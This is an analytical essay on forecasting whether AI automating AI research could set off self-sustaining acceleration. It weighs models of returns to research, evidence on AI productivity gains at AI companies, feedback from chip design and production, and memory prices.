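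*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes experiments in its model. AI has automated all the research labour, but the computing power for testing ideas stays fixed. If labour has a weight of 0.7 in research effort and experiments 0.3, the AI loop in the running example falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The total is then 0.89, compared with 1.1 without experiments, so progress fades even though people do none of the work.

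### Help with only some algorithms

AI may be good at improving some parts of the software and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the parts AI cannot improve start to limit it.

Suppose training a model requires two processes. AI can improve the first, which initially uses 90 units of computation, but not the second, which uses 10. A tenfold improvement in the first process reduces the total from 100 units to 19, so overall efficiency rises 5.3-fold. A second tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 10.9 units. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, however good the first process becomes, because the second still uses 10 units.

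The feedback weakens as the savings shrink. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the AI-assisted process raises overall efficiency by 0.9 per cent. After the first tenfold gain, the same improvement raises it by 0.47 per cent, and after the second, by 0.08 per cent. An AI loop that began at 0.8 would therefore fall to 0.42 and then to 0.07. Adding a direct effect of 0.4 gives a total for the AI-assisted process of 1.2 at first, then 0.82, then 0.47. Anyone who measured the loop during the initial spurt and assumed constant elasticities would wrongly forecast explosive growth.

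A low ceiling has a similar effect. If a program already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Davidson and Houlden apply this idea to software as a whole. In their model, the return to research falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at an assumed limit. If the return starts at 1.2, it falls below one after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the limit. With 30 doublings available, progress would accelerate for the first five, a 32-fold gain in efficiency. Progress would then continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

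Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples. AI agents pick faster but reach only the lower ones, which represent improvements such as replacing slow code with a faster library function. Suppose agents can find 40 per cent of the remaining improvements, while people find 10 per cent of whatever remains each year. Once the agents have found all the improvements within their reach, they have made as much progress as people would in nearly five years. People then continue to find 10 per cent of the remainder each year. The agents have permanently raised the level of efficiency but not its growth rate.

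Running more copies of the same agent does not help once the easy improvements have been made, so one agent may match one human while two agents achieve less than two humans. This is another sign that a single measure of research effort is wrong. A single measure of efficiency can also mislead, because two equally efficient programs may differ in how many easy improvements they have left. A forecaster can check for this by running an agent twice on the same problem, starting the second run from the code produced by the first. If the second run finds much less than people would with the same budget, the forecasting model needs to include which improvements remain as well as how many.

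The tree model also allows self-sustaining acceleration, because each new generation of agents may reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty state the condition in terms of time horizon, the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. Each doubling of the time horizon would have to improve the agents' research enough to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many useful improvements lie just above the agents' current reach. The jumps may be hard to see in aggregate data, because companies release models often and each human discovery can open up new work for agents.

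### Progress confined to easily checked tasks

An acceleration in AI research may not spread to everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, C₁, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, C₂, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only C₁ feeds back into research, so it replaces C in the condition for acceleration, and C₂ does not appear.

Broad capability can accelerate too only if efficiency gains continue to improve it. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, so that the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, while the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency falls by 0.2 per cent over the same gain. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 0.1 per cent, even though efficiency is accelerating.

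We might expect such a split because AI systems learn fastest where they can check their own work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that agents doing AI research can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. In biology, they may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields without a reliable automatic way to score answers, even with unlimited computation.

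If a forecast defines capability as the average time a system works before making a mistake, infinite capability means only that the system is perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test. It could still be poor at other tasks.

But the separation between narrow and broad capability may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to do well on research benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly improve its performance in other fields. A forecaster should therefore model the link from A to C₂ explicitly and try both a falling and a rising elasticity.

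### Algorithms that need more computation

The usual way to connect capability with efficiency and training computation is to multiply them:

C = AT

With this equation, better algorithms can replace any amount of computation, so a very small training run could produce an arbitrarily capable system if the algorithms were good enough. Forecasters have reason to doubt this, just as they have reason to doubt that students could replace Radford. The equation also conflicts with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the gains from some algorithms grow with scale.

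Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms improve capability only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Beyond T, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency drops from one to zero, the AI loop disappears, and only the direct effect of 0.4 remains. Automated researchers might keep producing better algorithms for some time, but they wouldn't increase capability until the company had more chips.

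The choice of equation also changes how to interpret past data. Researchers usually estimate A by dividing capability (C) by training computation (T). If the second equation is correct and A is already above T, then C/T equals T. All the measured growth in "algorithmic efficiency" would then come from larger training runs, and would stop when the runs stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason not to draw strong conclusions from this. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get more from a fixed amount of computation, although some academic laboratories with few chips do. If chips became scarce, or if a company asked its AI systems to improve themselves on fixed hardware, research could shift to such methods and the loop might continue. Past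 growth in A would then be a poor guide to the loop's strength, because it would mostly reflect progress on algorithms for larger training runs.

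## Estimating how strongly AI speeds up AI research today

Forecasters who accept the equations for self-sustaining acceleration still have to estimate how close today's AI is to meeting their conditions. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 and concluded that AI's help with research was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Their least certain input is how much more productive AI makes researchers. Evidence on this comes from surveys, code counts, spending figures and one outside investigation.

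### Calculating the threshold

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be written as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. One point is a small step. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

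They set the return to research at about 1. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, because models trained with 2.7 times as much computation (a factor of e) tend to score 6.5 points higher. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra computation does.

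The remaining number, the gain in research productivity per index point, has to exceed 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15 per cent. Suppose efficiency triples, which adds 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 index points. With a return to research of 1, research effort also has to triple to keep progress from slowing. If staff and chips stay fixed, the 7.1 points have to supply that whole increase, which requires about 15 per cent per point.

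To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, and progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

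The 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The survey also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain may not correspond exactly to the 16 points.

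### How the threshold depends on its assumptions

A newer estimate puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The same 9 per cent gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a 2026 estimate of progress with growth in effort from before coding agents were common. If AI was already doing some of the research, effort was growing faster than the number of people and chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they did not know how much of the research budget this computing represented.

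Even a small share could matter. Suppose AI coding accounted for an average of 5 per cent of research spending while growing at that pace, a continuous rate of 9.2 per year. If the other 95 per cent grew at ln 3, total effort grew at 0.05 × 9.2 + 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.5, or 4.5-fold a year. The threshold then depends on both growth rates:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
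|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 10% |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 0.7 | 21% |

The formula for the return to research also assumes steady growth, and a 100-fold jump in one input violates that assumption. The figure of 6.5 is uncertain too. If some algorithms help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, capability would respond less to efficiency when computation is fixed. Halving that response would double every threshold in the table.

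### What researchers report

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain was threefold in speed and between 1.4-fold and 2-fold in value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise much more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build a data dashboard that they would never have bothered to build by hand.

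The people who answered may not be typical. Only about 2 per cent of those METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains in the past.

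In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools tested are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a later trial, many developers would not take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR (2026) has suggested shorter experiments and higher pay to reduce this selection effect.

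Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people. Earlier Anthropic surveys had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. If the poll respondents were thinking of speed, their fourfold figure could be close to METR's threefold figure for speed and well above the true gain in value.

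### Code, decisions and spending

Anthropic also reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, this eightfold increase multiplies their research output by √8, or about 2.8.

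Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other research work. If code replaces other work poorly, people spend less time coding and more on other research, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce the observed amount of code. If it replaces other work well, people spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up in coding is enough to explain the same output.

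The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which reduces the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also produce code of little value because writing it has become easy or enjoyable. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but it excludes AI's help with reading, planning and writing.

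Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than researchers do. Kwa cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that the pace of progress varies with labour and computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers would then speed up progress 1.8-fold. The fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey would speed it up 2.1-fold, yet the company said in the same document that AI was "well short" of doubling its progress. Either the staff overstated their gains or labour matters less than Greenblatt assumes.

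The next table converts these gains into a return per index point, using the same 16 points throughout. The last column counts labour as 55 per cent of research effort.

| Source of estimate | Gain in researchers' output | Gain per index point | Gain in total effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, lowest median | 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| METR survey, highest median | 2-fold | 4.3% | 2.4% |
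| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5-fold | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4-fold | 8.7% | 4.8% |

Every figure in the last column is below even the 7 per cent threshold. However, today's return could be much higher than an average over 16 points, because more than half of the proportional growth in code per person at Anthropic came in the last two quarters. Kwa notes that code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

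Code counts are a poor measure of judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This win rate does not measure how much better the choices were, so it cannot be converted into a productivity gain. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. But AI may have taken over the easiest work first, and people may now do different work with the time they save.

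Spending on AI labour has grown fastest of all. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months amounts to doubling every four weeks, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that its own researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about monthly. This shows that people find the agents worth paying for, but spending doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produce. Spending that starts near zero can grow very quickly and still be a small part of the budget, and later spending may go to less valuable tasks.

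AI labour's share of research spending would be a more useful measure than its growth rate. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input is about equal to that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues use older data to estimate that one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If AI labour made up 20 per cent of research spending, a point would raise research effort by 3 to 6 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on this share.

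### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most recent evidence concerns the pace of progress itself. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

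The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are also confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80 per cent figure.

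A capability index can also rise faster because of a new training method. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of capability was best described by one trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for all other models. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. A forecaster who sees faster progress therefore needs separate evidence that the use of AI in research caused it.

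If AI did double Anthropic's progress, it must have raised researchers' productivity by much more, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Suppose better algorithms and more training computation each supplied half of past progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that progress through labour alone requires labour to become nine times as productive, because √9 = 3. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests that the productivity gain is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

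The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's method magnifies any error in the measured pace of progress. The same steps give a gain of 1.6² = 2.6 if progress is 1.3 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate for an earlier period, but a gain of 25 if progress is three times as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning level, but the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is different. A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new rate, or slow down again, even while its staff and chips keep growing. METR's result is evidence for a strong feedback loop, but one year of faster growth cannot show whether the acceleration would continue if staff and chips were held fixed.

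### Whether experiments need ever more computation

Fixed computing power would matter less if researchers could make up for it with better-designed experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far they can, using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, plentiful AI labour can compensate for scarce computing power, but if it is below one, computing power eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

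Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. Because larger models may require larger experiments, they also counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models each company could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

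The data cannot show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data contain no information about what happens when that number changes. The ratio is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The higher elasticity also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and it fell to 0.89, just below one, with a different method.

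Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, argued the case for a strong software loop in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, returns that high would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may learn little about very large models from small experiments, but point out that they can already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do so better.

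These returns describe fully automated research, so they do not conflict with the finding that today's loop is too weak. They also shrink if experiments remain necessary. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.66 to 1.05, which is mostly below the threshold of one. Companies could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

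### Whether the easy gains run out

AI agents may speed up research for a while and then run out of improvements they can find, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. METR tested this in July 2026 with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent increase in training speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress had almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars.

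That result comes from a single run on one small program, and a newer agent might get further. Still, dividing the agent's total improvement by its cost would make AI research look cheap, even though spending more on the same agent would add almost no improvement.

METR's staff saw no clear sign at Anthropic of diminishing returns or bottlenecks strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Researchers could test publicly for diminishing returns by repeating the NanoGPT experiment with each new model, starting from the best existing code. If new agents keep finding large improvements where older ones stopped, models are improving fast enough to make up for the easy ideas running out.

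## Adding chip design and chip manufacturing

So far, the software loop has run on the chips a company already has. AI could also help design better chips and make more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates these into two loops. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so that each chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run factories to make more chips.

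Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because that work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge passes from specialist to apprentice, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Production comes last because it needs capable robots. The delays in each loop follow the same order:

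| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, many months to print chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth's energy |

The chances are rough guesses for each loop by itself once AI does all the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Production has the highest chance because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above one. Scarcer raw materials would lower the return.

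The feedback loops also reinforce each other. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither alone is enough for acceleration, but better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers that a company can run, so together they provide 1.2 doublings, which is enough. Forethought therefore estimates a 75 per cent chance of acceleration from software and chip technology combined, which it calls an AI-technology explosion, and a 90 per cent chance of acceleration if production is also included, which it calls a "full-stack" explosion.

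### The return to chip research

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a famous example of diminishing returns, yet it implies a high return to research. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density.

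Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder", because going from 32 million times the 1970 density to 64 million times is a far larger step than the first doubling and would be expected to take more people. The return to research avoids this objection because it compares only growth rates. At a return of 5, research effort has to rise by only 15 per cent with each doubling to keep the growth rate steady. If AI did all the research on a fixed budget, doubling performance per dollar would double the number of AI researchers, which is far more than needed.

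Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from a return of about 5, measured for performance per dollar. They then make several adjustments:

- Thinking is perhaps 60 per cent of the input to chip research and equipment makes up the rest, which reduces the return to 3.
- Better chips allow companies to train more capable models as well as run more copies, which raises it to 6.
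- The easiest improvements are gone, which lowers it to 4.

They subtract a further, unspecified amount for physical limits and conclude that the return is still comfortably above 1. The second adjustment matters most and is the least certain, because it assumes that each doubling of computing power also doubles the research value of every computation.

The estimated return of 5 may also be too high because a count of researchers may leave out some of the help that engineers already had from computers. In that case, effective effort grew more than 18-fold. If it had grown twice as fast, the return would be about 2.6.

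### Whether the old return still holds

Chips are much closer to their physical limits than they were in 1971. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, depending on the measure, the trend has already stalled or will soon reach fundamental limits. The industry's own roadmap includes a similar warning, which *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* points out is based on a projected minimum useful size for transistors, not on manufacturing tools. Chips can also improve without smaller transistors, such as through faster memory and better links.

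Estimates of how much more energy-efficient chips can become are large but finite. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, finds that today's type of silicon chip could become another 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), uses an estimate of 200 times for the current technology. For other technologies it uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, or 3 × 10¹⁹ computations if each takes 10 erasures, as the paper assumes. Current chips perform about 10¹³ computations per joule, so the limit is about 3 million times higher. Reaching it would take another 21.5 doublings, as many as density went through between 1971 and 2014, but no one yet knows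 how to build chips that efficient.

A limit matters more when today's return is lower. Suppose the return declines to zero at the limit in the same way as in Davidson and Houlden's model of software. If chips can still improve 200-fold, a return that starts at 5 stays above one until chips are about 70 times better than today, while a return that starts at 1.2 falls below one after a 2.4-fold improvement.

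Recent data suggest a starting point well below 5. Performance per dollar has lately grown by about 25 per cent a year, doubling every three years. If research effort is still growing at its old rate of 7 per cent a year, the return is about 3.3. If effort is growing by 20 per cent a year, as it might in a boom, the return is only 1.2. Counting thinking as 60 per cent of the input reduces these figures to 2.0, which is above the threshold, and 0.7, which is below it. These estimates may be too low, because chip companies can raise prices when demand is strong, which hides technical progress. Even so, a forecast that extends the historical return of 5 needs a reason to expect chip research to become more productive again.

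### What AI does in chip design today

The best-known example is AlphaChip, which Google introduced in a 2020 preprint. It works on floorplanning, the stage when engineers decide where the large blocks of a circuit go. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that it could produce a layout in under six hours, a task that takes engineers months.

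AlphaChip treats the layout as a game. It starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. A second program then positions the clusters of small components around the blocks. AlphaChip receives a score based on wire length, packing density and wiring congestion, and uses reinforcement learning to improve it. Google first trains it on blocks from older chips so it starts each new design with some experience.

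According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of the TPU, its AI chip, and in other processors. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than in human layouts, and 25 blocks in the later Trillium. Shorter wires save power and time, but the chip as a whole does not improve by the same percentage.

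Outside researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older methods. Igor Markov, a specialist in circuit layout, drew on two independent evaluations to argue that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing (Markov, 2023). Simulated annealing is a decades-old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that one of the evaluations had skipped the training on earlier designs, used too little computing power and tested outdated chip technology.

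Cheng, Kahng and colleagues later reran that evaluation to answer these objections, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They started from Google's own pre-trained model, raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, doubled the recommended training and added designs for modern 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than Google's method, with far less computation. Cheng and colleagues left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claims. They also could not test Google's private TPU blocks, and as of November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code from the 2021 paper. Google may well get good results on its own chips, but the public evidence does not show that those results are due to AI.

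Newer AI systems work on other stages of chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had built the simplified circuit into a forthcoming TPU. A useful number for forecasting would be how much sooner a chip arrived because of AI, or how much more computing it gave per dollar, but neither can be worked out from shorter wires and simpler circuits alone.

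### What delays do to growth

Suppose each cycle of a feedback loop makes AI 30 per cent better. If a cycle takes four months, AI improves 2.2-fold a year (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). If a cycle takes three years, AI improves by 9 per cent a year (1.3^(1/3) ≈ 1.09).

| Length of cycle | Yearly growth at 30% per cycle | Gain per cycle needed for 2.2-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
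| 1 year | 30% | 2.2-fold |
| 2 years | 14% | 4.8-fold |
| 3 years | 9% | 10.6-fold |

A two-year cycle is realistic for new generations of chips. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, although it has since aimed for yearly releases. Factories take longer to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little over two and a half years.

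Companies can open a factory every year by overlapping projects that each take three years, but this does not shorten the feedback loop between AI and chips. If every new factory depends on the AI that existed three years earlier, and each three-year round still brings a 30 per cent gain, growth stays at 9 per cent a year. A forecaster should therefore measure the time from better AI to better or more numerous chips and back to better AI, which can be much longer than the time between product launches.

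Forethought expects the delays to shrink. AI would speed up the quick steps first, and the resulting progress could then shorten the slow ones. Chip design is one of the quick steps, since a new design can often go straight to an existing factory, whereas an improved ASML machine first has to be built and installed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the hardware loops, which start slowly, then take over. A forecast that simply adds the loops together would miss the gap between them.

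### Higher prices for memory

AI also adds to demand for components that factories cannot quickly supply. The clearest case in 2026 is DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose about 4 per cent. The 369 per cent is the increase in revenue, not in price as the headline suggests. Together, the two figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Some of this increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

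AI is the main cause of the increase in memory prices, though manufacturers' decisions about supply have added to it. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) attributes the rise to AI servers and reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the cost. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that phone memory is becoming more expensive even though phone production is shrinking, because manufacturers are moving capacity to servers. If consumers were driving the shortage, falling phone production should have eased it.

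The steepest rises in DRAM prices seem to be over. The market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). To rise 4.5-fold over the year, prices must have risen by an average of nearly 60 per cent a quarter in the previous three quarters. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports forecast rises of 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two. Compounded, the 2027 rises would leave prices 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end of that year than at its start. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, which would still leave them several times as high as in 2025.

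Price rises can slow while the shortage continues, because some long-term contracts keep prices within an agreed range. Buyers may then face smaller deliveries instead of higher bills. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites unnamed industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. That would be a much worse shortage than the price forecasts suggest, so forecasters should follow shipments as well as prices.

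Expensive memory reduces the computing power that a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rises by 50 per cent. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9 per cent, from 53 to 48 per cent of the 2026 total. That is hard to reconcile with growing sales of AI chips, unless the memory share includes memory built into those chips.

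Even a smaller effect would slow growth in computing power. Suppose memory makes up 47 per cent of the cost of new computing capacity and becomes 8 to 31 per cent more expensive in a year, while other prices stay the same. The same equipment then costs 4 to 15 per cent more. If performance per dollar would otherwise have grown 1.25-fold, it grows only 1.09-fold to 1.20-fold. If spending doubles, computing power then grows 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The 1.25 figure may already include some of the rise in memory prices, because Nvidia sells its AI chips with memory attached.

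To see whether AI chips or rented computing have also become more expensive, it is better to follow the hourly rent of one type of chip, such as the H100, on similar contracts than to rely on memory prices or Nvidia's revenue. Memory prices do not measure the price of either, and Nvidia's doubled revenue combines the number of chips with their price. Rent for an ageing chip should fall as better ones arrive, so even a steady rent would be a sign of scarcity.

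## Adding revenue, borrowing and spending on data centres

Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from higher spending on chips. AI affects this spending through a financial loop. Better models bring in more revenue, AI companies use the money to rent more computing power, and cloud companies buy more chips to supply it. The extra computing power helps produce better models. Investors can speed up the loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, and can reverse it by losing confidence.

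### An equation for the financial loop

Let m be the revenue a company earns next year for each dollar it spends on computing this year. Let s be next year's computing spending as a share of next year's revenue. Computing spending then grows each year by a factor of

g = s × m

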